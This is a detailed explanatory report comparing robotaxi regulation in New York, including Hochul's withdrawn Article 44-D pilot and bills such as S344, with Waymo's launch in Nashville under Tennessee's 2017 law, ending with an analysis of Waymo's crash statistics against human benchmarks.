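Hochul put the plan in Part E of her transportation budget bill. It would have added an Article 44-D, on for-hire autonomous vehicles, to the Vehicle and Traffic Law. Cars operating under it would have been exempt from section 1226, which requires drivers to keep a hand on the wheel.

Article 44-D barred robotaxis from any city with a million or more people, and New York City is the only one in the state. Elsewhere, a company could sell rides if the head of the DMV authorized it. To qualify, it had to:

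- pay a $1 million application fee, of which the DMV would keep a quarter if it turned the company down
- show at least $5 million in financial security for its entire network
- obey the state's traffic and vehicle safety laws
- demonstrate enough local support
- meet any other criteria the DMV chose, such as the likely effect on local workers

The company would also have had to apply for renewal every four years, at a cost of $500,000.

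Some of these conditions were weaker than they sound. Article 44-D required $5 million in financial security for a whole fleet carrying the public, the same amount the 2017 law requires for a single test car.

The bill's requirement for local support would not have given cities a veto, although news reports described the plan as letting them opt in. Support could have come from "municipal, county or other local stakeholders", and the head of the DMV would have decided whether there was enough. The DMV could have approved a service over a mayor's objection if, for example, the county government and local businesses wanted it. It could also have refused any application at its own discretion, so approvals would have depended heavily on who ran the agency.

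The governor's office called the plan a "limited deployment", but Article 44-D didn't cap the number of cars or require companies to publish any data. The DMV would have had to add either requirement by regulation.

Article 44-D defined AV technology more clearly than the existing 2017 law does. It described a system that can perform all of the driving, while the 2017 law refers to "part or all" of it. The new definition would have excluded a Level 2 system like the one DOT believes Tesla was using in New York.

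### How long the pilot would have lasted

According to New York State's memo in support of the bill, Article 44-D would be a pilot program beginning one year after enactment, and all of Part E would expire on April 1, 2028. If the legislature had passed the budget on time, the pilot would have run for 12 months, from April 2027 to April 2028. Hochul didn't sign off on the budget until May 28, which would have shortened the pilot to about ten months.

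The period of actual service could have been even shorter. Unlike Part D of the same bill, which covered speed limiters for repeat speeders, Part E had no clause letting officials write regulations before the law took effect. The DMV might therefore not have been able to finish its rules until after the pilot had begun, and companies would then have needed time to apply.

But the bill's wording doesn't match the memo. In Part E, the 2028 date applies only to the 2017 testing law, and Article 44-D has no end date. The omission doesn't look like a drafting convention, because Part D has its own expiration date, in 2031. Renewal every four years would also make little sense in a 12-month program.

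Courts normally follow the text of a law over a memo about it, so if the legislature had passed Part E as written, paid driverless service outside New York City would probably have been permanent. It could even have outlasted the testing law. In that case, from April 2028 an authorized company could have sold driverless rides in Buffalo, while a new company could not have tested there with a safety driver whose hands were off the wheel.

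The governor withdrew the plan before anyone had to resolve the conflict. If she brings it back, legislators will need to read the bill to see whether it proposes a short trial or a lasting change.

### The withdrawal in February

Hochul dropped the plan on February 19, about four weeks after the bill was introduced. She did it through her 30-day amendments, which Streetsblog's *Friday Headlines* described as a governor's last chance to change a budget proposal before legislators respond. Her spokesperson, Sean Butler, said that after conversations with stakeholders, including legislators, "it was clear that the support was not there to advance this proposal".

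The timing surprised people on both sides. In Streetsblog's *Gov. Hochul Just Says ‘Way-No’ to Driverless Cabs* (2026), the political strategist Jack O'Donnell said it seemed "almost unprecedented" for a governor to drop her own initiative at that stage. Karines Reyes, a Bronx Assembly member who opposed the plan, said she and her colleagues hadn't yet met to discuss it. She thought the governor must have been hearing from people outside the legislature.

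Taxi drivers' groups were among the most vocal opponents. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents more than 20,000 taxi and rideshare drivers, fought the plan even though it excluded New York City. Its director, Bhairavi Desai, told Transport Topics that upstate drivers who lost their jobs would come to the city for work. She also doubted that Waymo would settle for a few cars in Rochester when most of the market was in the city. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, had more or less confirmed this a week earlier, saying that a launch elsewhere in the state would be "an opportunity to grow more fans".

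The Independent Drivers Guild, a drivers' group that Uber supports, also welcomed the withdrawal. It backs a ban on robotaxis and wants the state to study their effects. Streetsblog called the governor's reversal good news for Uber, which would have faced a new competitor. Uber therefore had a motive to oppose the plan, but that doesn't show that it asked Hochul to drop it.

Street safety and transit groups were skeptical, but some wanted to change the plan rather than kill it. In a February letter, *Autonomous Vehicles Act with Caution* (Rochester Beacon, 2026), several groups asked for public data reporting, oversight of remote operators and a way for police to ticket driverless cars. They also asked for a time-limited license, with a review of safety, traffic, emergency services and the local workforce before each renewal. Article 44-D listed nearly the same subjects, but only as things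 the DMV "may" consider. A revised bill could have met most of these requests without abandoning driverless service. The unions' objection, that the service would replace drivers, is much harder to meet.

The plan's supporters included business groups and some disability advocates. Kevin Schwab of CenterState CEO, an economic development group, told Streetsblog that robotaxis could fill gaps in places too spread out for good public transit.

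Waymo told Bloomberg it was "disappointed" and would work with the legislature. It told Streetsblog it would keep engaging with the governor as well.

The pilot may have had more support in the State Senate than the governor's office suggested. BillTrack50's *NY S09008* (2026) shows that the title of the Senate's version of the budget bill, dated March 9, still referred to "allowing for-hire autonomous vehicles outside of New York City", more than two weeks after Hochul had withdrawn the idea. The Senate may have put the pilot back in as a negotiating position, or its staff may have left the old title in place. The final budget bill did not include the pilot, and Part E only extended the testing law, according to the New York State Assembly's summary.

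### The bill to legalize driverless cars statewide

After the withdrawal, Senator Jeremy Cooney of Rochester, who chairs the Senate Transportation Committee, told Newsday that he planned to work on AV legislation outside the budget. Cooney already had a bill, S344. His earlier version, from March 2022, died in committee, according to LegiScan's *NY S08468* (2022).

Cooney most recently amended S344, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the vehicle and traffic law* (2025), in 2026. The Assembly has a matching bill, according to *Robotaxis in NYC*, a guide by the advocacy group Open Plans.

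S344 would go much further than Hochul's plan. Anyone could operate a driverless car on public roads, for hire or otherwise, if the car met certain technical standards. The operator would have to send the DMV proof of insurance and a plan for dealing with police, but would not have to wait for the DMV to approve the service. The automated system would legally count as a licensed driver.

The main technical standard is that the car must be able to stop safely if its system fails. It must also have two kinds of sensor that can track obstacles if its cameras stop working. Waymo's cars appear to qualify because they have radar and lidar, but a car that relied on cameras alone, which has been Tesla's approach, would not.

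The bill also covers traffic tickets, which Article 44-D left unclear. A car's owner would be liable for its violations, and the city or town could mail the owner a notice. The notice would have to identify the police officer who saw the violation.

S344 would stop most cities from making their own rules for AVs, which is known as preemption. Buffalo and Rochester, for example, could not charge robotaxi companies a special fee or set extra performance standards. But the bill exempts cities with five million or more people, so New York City could still regulate AVs.

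That exception might be enough for the city to keep robotaxis out. The bill lets the city make rules "governing the operation" of AVs, and a court might have to decide whether such rules could amount to a ban. At a minimum, the TLC could keep its current rules against for-hire AVs. DOT would probably have to rewrite its permit rule, which is written for companies that already have a testing permit from the DMV.

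Waymo would therefore still need the cooperation of Mayor Mamdani's administration. Cooney has argued that if other mayors permit autonomous vehicles, Mamdani "can't be the outlier", according to Governing.

A robotaxi company would also have to pay $5 million before starting in New York City, and $1 million a year after that. The money would go toward training and job programs for people with TLC licenses. Divided among only the roughly 20,000 drivers that the Taxi Workers Alliance represents, the first payment would be $250 each and the annual one $50. The bill also directs the money to the city's "department of motor vehicles", which doesn't exist, so legislators would need to correct the bill.

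### The ban and the smaller bills

Senators Luis Sepúlveda and Julia Salazar introduced a bill with the opposite aim on January 27, 2026, about a week after the governor's budget bill. The New York State Senate's *Take the Wheel Act* (2026) would require every automated vehicle that carries passengers for hire to have a human driver behind the steering wheel who is "engaged in the task of driving". Reyes sponsors the bill in the Assembly.

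The ban would change little at first, because state law already prevents paid driverless rides. It would mainly affect any attempt to introduce robotaxis gradually. The bill could rule out paid rides even with a trained person at the wheel, because a safety driver who only watches the road may not be "engaged in the task of driving". It would not stop Waymo from testing without passengers, or a later legislature from repealing the ban and legalizing robotaxis.

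Senator Patricia Fahy proposed a much narrower change on May 15, while the budget was still unfinished. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the vehicle and traffic law* (2026) would allow driverless cars only in Albany and Rensselaer counties, until July 1, 2028. Most of its text matches S344, including the ban on local rules, but it has no exception for any city, so Albany's mayor and council could not refuse the service or add conditions to it. Hochul's plan was vague about local support but did require some.

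Fahy's bill would have taken effect immediately, giving companies a little over two years if legislators had passed it in May. A New York State Senate page shows an Assembly version with the same terms. LegiList's *S 10473* (2026) records no progress in the Senate since the day Fahy introduced her bill.

Another New York State bill would leave the decision largely to New York City. It would bar AVs from taxi and for-hire work there unless the TLC created a license for them and the company obtained one.

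| Proposal | Where companies could sell driverless rides | Power of local governments | Payments | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 44-D (Hochul) | Outside New York City, with DMV approval | Could express support or opposition, which the DMV would weigh | $1 million, then $500,000 every four years | Withdrawn February 19, 2026 |
| S344 (Cooney) | Statewide | None, except that New York City could make its own rules | In New York City, $5 million, then $1 million a year | In Senate Transportation Committee |
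| S10473 (Fahy) | Albany and Rensselaer counties, until July 1, 2028 | None | None | In Senate Transportation Committee |
| S9038 (Sepúlveda) | Nowhere | None | None | In Senate Transportation Committee |

All three Senate bills in the table went to the committee that Cooney chairs, which gives Cooney considerable influence over the proposed ban. But that influence hasn't been enough to get S344 passed, which suggests that the obstacle is the wider legislature or its leaders.

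### What Waymo and Uber spent

Waymo spent about $1.1 million lobbying New York state officials in the first half of 2026, the ninth-highest total in the state, according to preliminary state data in *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year* (Jefferson, 2026). Uber reported $10.3 million over the same six months, and Citizens for Affordable Rates, a group that Uber backs, reported $12.7 million.

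The last two figures overlap, because $9.1 million of Uber's spending was money it gave to the group. Counting that money only once, Uber and the group spent about $13.8 million. Jefferson's later article on Waymo's campaign puts their total at more than $15 million, but that appears to be the earlier figure plus Waymo's spending.

Uber gave most of its money to Citizens for Affordable Rates, which campaigned on a different issue, Hochul's plan to lower car insurance costs by limiting what crash victims can recover. Most of that plan became law. The group spent almost all of its lobbying money on marketing and advertising. Uber spent about $1.2 million beyond what it gave the group, close to Waymo's total.

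Blair Horner of the New York Public Interest Research Group, a government watchdog, told Jefferson that Uber "spent as much as it had to spend in order to win", which implies that Waymo lost because it spent too little. The spending figures are weak evidence for that, though it may be partly true. They cover January through June, and Hochul dropped the robotaxi plan on February 19, so Waymo may have spent much of its $1.1 million after it had lost. The companies also faced different opponents. Uber's main opponents on insurance were trial lawyers, whose association spent $715,000, while Waymo faced unions, whose influence in an election year doesn't depend mainly on what they spend on lobbyists.

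The political committee of Uber's group also spent $11.97 million supporting Hochul's primary campaign between January and June. This spending generally makes it harder to separate her policies from Uber's interests, but there is no direct evidence that it affected her decision on robotaxis.

### A Better Road Forward

Waymo now funds its own public campaign, A Better Road Forward, which launched in mid-September 2026 and describes itself as a "statewide coalition of New Yorkers". It is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may lobby and generally doesn't have to name its donors publicly. Waymo confirmed to Jefferson that it provides funding as well as "advice and support", but did not say how much money it gives.

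Basil Seggos, a former state environmental commissioner, chairs the advisory board. Besides Christine Quinn and Mark Schroeder, its members include Rev. Mark Blue of the Buffalo NAACP, Julie Samuels of the industry group Tech:NYC and Kenny Burgos, a former Assembly member who now leads an apartment owners' association. The group plans to hold community events, collect testimonials and buy advertising.

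The choice of members suggests that Waymo learned some lessons from February. Schroeder, who ran the DMV for nearly a decade, said he would talk to legislators and unions as part of his role, and noted that all 3,000 DMV employees had belonged to a union. Blue and Schroeder both have ties to Buffalo, where Waymo could expect to start if the state again left New York City out.

However, Waymo spokesperson Ethan Teichner called for a "statewide framework", which is broader than the governor's plan and closer to S344.

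The group will also make Waymo's spending harder to track. If the group reports its own lobbying, anyone comparing the 2027 totals will need to include that lobbying and subtract whatever Waymo gave the group, as with Uber and Citizens for Affordable Rates.

Opponents have been organizing too. In April, City & State (2026) reported on the first public meeting of a coalition against AVs, which brought together union members, churchgoers and labor organizers. John Chiarello, the president of Transport Workers Union Local 100, which represents the city's subway and bus workers, called the technology a "tsunami".

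### The 2027 session

Hochul won re-election in November. *Here's where key legislation stands with Gov. Kathy Hochul* (Lewis, 2026) covers how she might act before the end of the year on bills awaiting her decision. None of the robotaxi bills is known to have passed either house, and as of early December, neither Hochul nor Cooney had announced a plan for 2027.

The 2026 bills will expire with the two-year legislative session at the end of December. Cooney, Fahy and Sepúlveda will have to reintroduce their bills in January, with new numbers, and start over in committee. Hochul's next budget proposal is also due in January and would be the obvious place for her to revive the pilot. After the election, she may have less reason to avoid a fight with the unions, but she would still need votes from legislators who work closely with them.

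If Hochul proposed the same one-year delay and legislators passed the budget on time, the first paid driverless rides outside New York City could begin in April 2028. S344 would take effect 90 days after becoming law, so passing it in June 2027 would allow driverless service upstate by fall 2027. In New York City, Waymo would still have to wait for the TLC to change its rules.

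## How Nashville went from testing to paid rides

A 2017 Tennessee law allows driverless rides and bars cities from adding their own conditions, so Waymo didn't need a permit or the city's consent to sell driverless rides in Nashville. Waymo went from its first drives there to a service open to everyone in about a year and a half.

### From the first drives to an open service

Waymo began testing in Nashville in early 2025, according to TechYes' *Waymo is live in Nashville* (2026). The company usually starts in a city by having people drive its cars to map the streets, so it probably did that first. It isn't clear when the cars began driving themselves with a safety driver. In New York, the city permit shows the earliest date Waymo could lawfully have done this, but Tennessee has no such permit, so there is no official record of the change.

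On September 17, 2025, Waymo and the ride-hailing company Lyft announced a partnership in Nashville. In *Bringing fully autonomous rides to Nashville, in partnership with Lyft* (2025), Waymo promised driverless operations "in the coming months" and public riders in 2026. It met both targets. On February 9, 2026, Waymo said it had gone "fully autonomous" in the city, according to NTD's *Waymo Goes Fully Autonomous in Nashville* (2026). This meant it was running cars with nobody in the driver's seat, seven weeks before its New York permits expired.

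Waymo took its first invited riders in Nashville eight weeks later, on April 7, and opened the service to everyone on June 25. In the second week of September, Lyft began matching its customers with Waymo's cars. *Lyft expands its Waymo robotaxi partnership in Nashville* (Tamburin and Muller, 2026) called the city the testing ground for this arrangement, because Lyft's app didn't offer Waymo rides anywhere else. On September 22, Waymo began letting teenagers aged 13 to 17 hail rides through accounts linked to a parent's or guardian's.

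Waymo was already testing at Nashville's airport when it launched in the city in April, but it didn't begin airport service until October 13, and then only for selected riders (Byrom, 2026, *Waymo Officially Begins Service At BNA*). Airports generally control which companies can pick up passengers at their curbs, so the six-month gap may reflect negotiations as well as testing.

### The terms of the service

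The original service area covered about 60 square miles around the city center, including Downtown, Broadway's bars, Midtown, Music Row, 12 South, Germantown, North Nashville, East Nashville and Inglewood. In September, Waymo still didn't serve outlying areas such as Bellevue, Antioch and Madison. By late October the service area had grown to about 80 square miles and included the Nashville Zoo and the Green Hills mall (Byrom, 2026, *Waymo Expands Service Area In Nashville, Now 80 Square Miles*). That is roughly a sixth of Davidson County, which Nashville's metropolitan government covers. The cars didn't use highways at launch, and Waymo was still mapping those roads in October.

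Waymo owns the cars and is responsible for how they drive. Flexdrive, a fleet management company that Lyft bought in 2020, charges, cleans, inspects and repairs them. The Next Web's *Waymo robotaxis go live on the Lyft app in Nashville* describes Flexdrive's new depot as an 80,000-square-foot site with more than 70 full-time workers. The depot, near the airport, was due to open on October 12, according to Byrom's *Hundreds Of Waymo Vehicles To Be Added In Nashville Fleet* (2026).

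Waymo needed the depot to expand. It reportedly started with about two dozen cars in April and plans to have hundreds. Axios (2026) pointed out at the launch that charging and maintenance could limit how fast Waymo's services grow. They could do so even where the law doesn't limit fleet size.

The two apps share one fleet. Lyft doesn't charge extra for a Waymo, and its customers can decline one and wait for a human driver.

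### Whether riders paid from the start

Waymo probably charged riders from April 7, although its launch announcement didn't mention fares. On the day of the launch, TechYes counted Nashville among 11 cities where Waymo "operates commercially". In September 2025, the company had declined to tell Transport Topics what it would charge in Nashville, or whether prices would differ between the two apps.

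The only price information from the first weeks comes from AutoKaam's *52 Complaints, No Control*, a late-April commentary that strongly criticizes the rollout. It reports that passengers said their rides cost about twice as much as conventional ride-hailing. AutoKaam gives no fares and seems to have taken the comparison from a local news report, so "twice as much" is a rough guess at best. The passengers' complaints are better evidence that they were paying for rides within three weeks of the launch.

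There is no sign of a free introductory period, and Waymo had no legal reason to offer one. Tennessee's law treats "commercial use" like any other driverless operation, so a company that can lawfully operate driverless cars can also charge for rides in them.

### What Tennessee's law requires

Tennessee's Automated Vehicles Act (*Public Chapter No. 474*) took effect on June 6, 2017, about two months after New York's testing law. It applies to systems with "high or full automation", which can drive without human supervision. That includes Waymo's Level 4 cars but not Level 2 systems, so the act avoids the ambiguity that arose in New York over Tesla's Cybercabs.

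Under the act, an automated car can drive on public roads "without a human driver physically present in the vehicle" if it meets three conditions:

- It can obey the state's traffic and vehicle laws, and its manufacturer certified that it met federal safety standards when it was built, unless it has an exemption.
- It can bring itself to a reasonably safe state if the automated system fails.
- It has a valid registration, which must identify it as an automated vehicle if it is registered in Tennessee.

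The act originally had a fourth condition, at least $5 million in insurance per incident, but legislators set it to expire on July 1, 2021, and the current Tennessee Code's *Operation of ADS-operated vehicle without human driver* (2017) does not include it. Tennessee's ordinary insurance rules, which require far less, presumably apply instead. New York still requires $5 million, even for a test car.

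No state agency has to approve a driverless service before it starts. The company doesn't apply for a permit, submit test results or report its mileage. The only department the act defines is the Department of Revenue, which handles vehicle registration.

Waymo's Jaguars could meet the first condition fairly easily because they were built as ordinary cars with steering wheels and pedals. The second is harder, but the act doesn't say how or to whom a company must prove that its cars can stop safely, so in practice the company judges this for itself.

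Tennessee relies mainly on penalties and lawsuits after something has gone wrong. Knowingly running a car with an empty driver's seat is a Class A misdemeanor, the state's most serious kind, unless the car meets the act's conditions. After a crash, the car must stay at the scene and its owner must promptly contact the police. Injured people can sue under ordinary negligence and product liability law. The act treats the automated system as the driver for traffic violations and for deciding whether a car's owner is liable for a crash.

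Waymo's months of mapping, tests with safety drivers and waiting list were therefore voluntary precautions. A less careful company could legally have put driverless cars on Nashville's streets on its first day, provided the cars met the three conditions. Tennessee's approach depends heavily on companies' judgment, at least until a serious crash shows how well the penalties work.

The act also has no sunset date. A late state budget can't interrupt driverless service in Nashville as it interrupted testing in New York.

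### The bar on city rules

Tennessee cities and counties can't "prohibit or regulate" the use of a car that complies with the act, "by ordinance, resolution, or any other means". Nashville therefore couldn't adopt a permit rule like NYC DOT's, and even a local requirement to report crashes or mileage would probably be invalid. The section was still in the state code in 2025, according to Justia's *Automated Vehicles Act* (2025).

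The act protects only cars that also comply "with all laws of the political subdivision", so robotaxis still have to follow ordinary local rules, such as parking limits and street closures. A city might argue that these laws include its taxi licensing rules, but under another section, the act "exclusively governs" permission to operate driverless cars, including for commercial use. Nashville's Transportation Licensing Commission therefore probably couldn't require Waymo to get a license the way New York's TLC could.

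Nashville's transportation department knew well before Waymo arrived that it had no authority over autonomous vehicle companies. Its director, Diana Alarcon, stressed communication with them for that reason in January 2024, according to Route Fifty's *City officials plead for more say in how AVs are deployed* (2024).

Nashville can't compel Waymo to do more than state law and ordinary local rules require, so the city has had to rely on cooperation. Its transportation department talked to Waymo about the road tests in 2025 and set up a page for complaints about autonomous vehicles on hubNashville, the city's service request system. Waymo told the Nashville Scene that it considers local regulations when it chooses a new market. The newspaper's editor also found that Waymo's app blocked some routes and pickup points when the city closed streets for a marathon in April.

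### How Nashville received the service

On April 10, three days after the launch, a driverless Waymo stopped and blocked a downtown intersection. A police officer got into the car and moved it out of the crosswalk, according to *Watch Tenn. Police Officer Move Self‑Driving Waymo Vehicle Blocking Traffic* (2026). Nashville's officers had already been trained for such incidents. Because Waymo's remote workers don't normally steer the cars, the police may have to move one that gets stuck.

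Other problems followed. AutoKaam mentions a car that got stuck in a crowd near Lower Broadway and another that appeared to ignore a school bus. In May, several Waymos had trouble while waiting at a train crossing, and a couple pulled out of their lane and blocked oncoming traffic, according to NewsChannel 5's *Police in Nashville can now issue Waymo traffic citations under new law*. The station knew of no serious injuries in the first month or so of service.

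Mayor Freddie O'Connell told NewsChannel 5 that "we've already seen some difficult scenarios" after only a few weeks with a few cars. Vice Mayor Angie Henderson was more forgiving, saying Nashville's "messy, busy streets" could challenge any vehicle.

In less than three weeks, the city received 52 complaints that mentioned Waymo, or roughly two per car if the fleet was about two dozen cars. The total shows that people noticed the cars and were often annoyed by them, but it doesn't measure how safely the cars drove. Several people may have reported the same stuck car, and human drivers don't have a city web page devoted to complaints about them.

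A former test driver told the local station WSMV that he quit because he had been through near-collisions and seen the system behave erratically on Nashville's streets, the Nashville Scene reported. He spoke anonymously, and he was describing the testing period, when a person sits behind the wheel to catch such mistakes.

Waymo also had prominent supporters. Tennessee's governor, Bill Lee, praised the service for expanding mobility "in ways we couldn't achieve on our own". AgeWell Middle Tennessee, which works with older adults, welcomed another way for them to get around. James Brown, the president of the National Federation of the Blind of Tennessee, said Waymo had freed him from depending on other people for every ride. Waymo chose these endorsements for its own announcements, so they don't show how common such support is. An informal poll of *The Tennessean*'s readers found them evenly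 divided.

Drivers were less welcoming. Monique McClain, co-president of the Tennessee Drivers' Union, told the Nashville Scene in 2025 that robotaxis were "a way to phase us out". The union represents about 400 people who drive for companies such as Uber and Lyft.

### Bills to ticket robotaxis or ban them

The 2017 act made the automated system responsible for traffic violations but didn't explain how an officer should ticket a car with nobody in it. State legislators addressed this just before the launch with Senate Bill 2253. Both houses passed the bill on March 23, 2026, and it took effect on April 13, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 2253* (2026). Police can now mail a citation to the car's registered owner within 20 business days of the violation.

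Police departments don't have to use this power. According to LegiList's *SB 2253* (2026), the amended bill allows a state or local agency to adopt a ticketing policy, which must follow the procedure in the law. Waymo said it had worked on the bill with Nashville's government. The tickets probably matter more to the company as a public record of how often its cars break the rules than as a cost.

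Another bill would have stopped the service by requiring a licensed person behind the wheel of any automated vehicle that carries passengers or goods commercially, watching the system and able to take over at any moment. Senator Becky Massey, a Republican from Knoxville, sponsored the bill, Senate Bill 310. BillTrack50's *TN SB0310* (2025) dates it to January 2025, and legislators later deferred it to 2026. The House version was still in committee on March 17, 2026, three weeks before Waymo took its first public riders, according to LegiList's *HB 1168*. There is no record of either version passing. A new legislature meets in January 2027, so supporters of a ban would have to introduce a new bill.

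At least one Tennessee mayor wanted robotaxis in his city. Tim Kelly of Chattanooga said in 2025 that he had asked Waymo to come.

### Why the two cities diverged

The legal difference dates mostly from 2017. New York gave companies temporary permission to test with a person in the car, while Tennessee gave them permanent permission to operate without one. Waymo can't sell rides in New York unless the legislature changes the law, and in 2026 legislators left a bill to legalize driverless cars in committee. In Tennessee, Waymo's opponents would need to change the law to stop it. Legislators there didn't pass a bill to ban driverless taxis in 2026, so Waymo could start selling rides in Nashville.

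Organized opposition helps explain why New York's law hasn't changed. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance has about 50 times as many members as the Tennessee Drivers' Union, which formed in 2024, seven years after Tennessee legalized driverless cars.

Street conditions explain much less of the difference between the two cities. Manhattan is denser than Nashville, but New York law required safety drivers in Waymo's cars, so the company never reached the stage where density would matter. In Nashville, practical matters such as testing and depot space seem to have affected how quickly Waymo expanded.

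The state had left Nashville's government no say in whether to accept robotaxis, so Mayor O'Connell could not approve the service, refuse it or ask for conditions. Officials elsewhere can learn from how the cars have performed in Nashville, but the launch doesn't show that the city endorsed them.

| Step | New York City | Nashville | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | Waymo decides; no permit needed. Waymo mapped parts of the city in 2021 and has driven only by hand since April 2026. | Waymo decides; no permit needed. Probably began in early 2025. | None in law |
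| Tests with a safety driver | The DMV and then DOT decide. Waymo needs two permits and $5 million in insurance. The city permit took about two months to get and lasted just over seven. | Waymo decides; no permit needed. Start date not public. | Law |
| Tests with nobody in the driver's seat | The legislature and governor must first change state law. Not reached. | Waymo decides, if its cars meet the act's three conditions. Announced February 9, 2026, about a year after the first drives. | Law |
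| Paid rides for invited riders | The legislature and governor must allow them, and the TLC must change its rules. Not reached. | No further approval needed. Began April 7, 2026, eight weeks after the driverless announcement. | Law, which politics has kept in place |
| Service open to everyone | Requires the same changes as invited rides. Not reached. | Waymo decides. Began June 25, 2026, eleven weeks after the first invited rides. | Law in New York; Waymo's own schedule in Nashville |
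| City oversight | DOT can refuse, suspend or revoke a testing permit, and the TLC controls for-hire service. | The city can enforce ordinary traffic and parking rules but can't regulate AVs. | State preemption in Tennessee |
| Position in December 2026 | No known permit; manual driving only. | Open to everyone across about 80 square miles and available on two apps, with airport rides for selected riders at last report. | Law, which politics has kept in place |

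## Judging whether the cars are safe enough

### What eight cars without a crash can show

Waymo's eight cars finished their New York tests without a reported collision. But they drove so few miles that average human drivers would very probably have done the same.

Suppose a car crashes *r* times per mile on average, and crashes are independent of each other. The chance of driving *N* miles without a crash is then e^(−*rN*), which falls to 5% when *rN* is about 3. After *N* miles with no crash, the 95% upper limit on the crash rate is therefore about 3/*N*. A clean record makes a higher rate unlikely, but the true rate could be anywhere below the limit.

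If Waymo's "thousands" of self-driving miles in New York came to 10,000, the upper limit is 3/10,000, or 300 crashes per million miles. The national rate for human drivers in 2022 was 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, counting only police-reported crashes, according to Waymo's safety data page. The New York record is therefore consistent with any crash rate from almost zero to about 90 times the human rate.

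An average human driver would have about a 97% chance of covering 10,000 miles without a police-recorded crash. People don't report many of their minor crashes, so the true crash rate is higher. Even if it is twice as high, the chance of driving that far without a crash is still about 94%.

To show with 95% confidence that its cars' crash rate was below 3.3, Waymo would have needed to drive about 900,000 miles without a crash, which would have taken its eight cars about 55 years at the assumed pace. Better evidence has to come from cities where Waymo's cars drive without a person at the wheel who could prevent crashes.

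### How Waymo compares itself with human drivers

Waymo regularly publishes a comparison of its crash rate with that of human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) covered the latest version in September. That version includes 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

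The calculation has five steps:

1. Waymo counts the miles its cars drove without a human driver.
2. It counts its crashes from the reports that AV companies must file with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It includes crashes that other people caused, and classifies each one by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside the car.
3. It builds a human benchmark (the crash rate of human drivers with which it compares its own) from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties. The benchmark excludes freeways.
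4. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because human crash rates differ between parts of a city.
5. It raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32% that drivers don't report to the police.

Both rates count crashed vehicles, not crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A Waymo that hits another car after 100 miles has the same record as either of them. Comparing it with one crash per 200 miles would make it seem to crash twice as often as they do.

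| Type of crash | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% fewer |

Waymo also reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists.

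Waymo's advantage in injury crashes doesn't depend much on the adjustment for unreported crashes. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower. Waymo doesn't adjust the other two human rates, which probably makes its advantage look slightly smaller than it is.

A Waymo has no driver and often no passenger, so there may be nobody inside to be hurt, but this probably explains little of the difference in injury crashes. Airbags deploy in an empty car too, and the reduction in airbag crashes is as large as the reduction in injury crashes.

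The figure for serious crashes is based on only three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Chance can easily affect a count that small, but the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. The count could also rise, because Waymo classifies a crash as serious only after it obtains the police report.

Results for single cities need more caution. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, where it had none in 8.6 million miles. This is weak evidence, because the 3/*N* rule puts the upper limit on its rate there at 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human benchmark of 0.22. The same percentage is strong evidence in Los Angeles, where Waymo had no serious crashes in 67 million miles. The upper limit there is 0.045, well below the benchmark of 0.15.

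The benefit also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 the benchmark predicted. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, nearly half of all its injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169. The software can do less to prevent a rear-end crash when the Waymo is in front.

### The papers behind the figures

Waymo's researchers set out the method in peer-reviewed papers. An early one, by Kusano and colleagues in 2024, covered 7.1 million miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), it found 80% fewer injury crashes but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes overall. Kusano and colleagues extended the work to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025).

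The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo took a different approach, using liability insurance claims. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were almost as large, at 86% and 90%, compared with people driving recent models, which have better safety features. The age of human drivers' cars therefore explains little of Waymo's advantage.

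Liability claims also depend partly on who was at fault, while Waymo's crash rates include crashes regardless of fault. The two methods therefore have different weaknesses, and both show large reductions.

### "13-fold" and "92% fewer"

When Waymo launched in Nashville in April 2026, it advertised a "13 fold reduction" in serious crashes. Waymo has also described this result, which comes from 170 million miles of driving, as 92% fewer serious crashes. The two figures are equivalent, because dividing a rate by 13 leaves about 8% of it.

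Percentages and multiples can give very different impressions of the same change. Waymo had 92% fewer serious crashes than expected of human drivers in the data through December 2025 and 95% fewer in the data through June 2026, which sounds like a small improvement. Expressed as multiples, the reduction went from 13-fold to 19-fold, which sounds like a large one. The published figures imply that Waymo's total was three serious crashes by both dates, though it drove another 100 million miles in between. The number expected of human drivers rose from about 38 to 58.

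By the time Waymo opened its Nashville service to everyone in June, the figure was 94%. Waymo said this "standard carries into every mile we drive in Tennessee". The calculation used only miles driven in other cities. That record is a good reason to expect safe driving in Nashville, but it doesn't measure how safely the cars drive there.

### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that car insurers fund, published its own analysis in July 2026. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how researchers took the crash reports that AV companies filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes on public roads. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining crash to the police.

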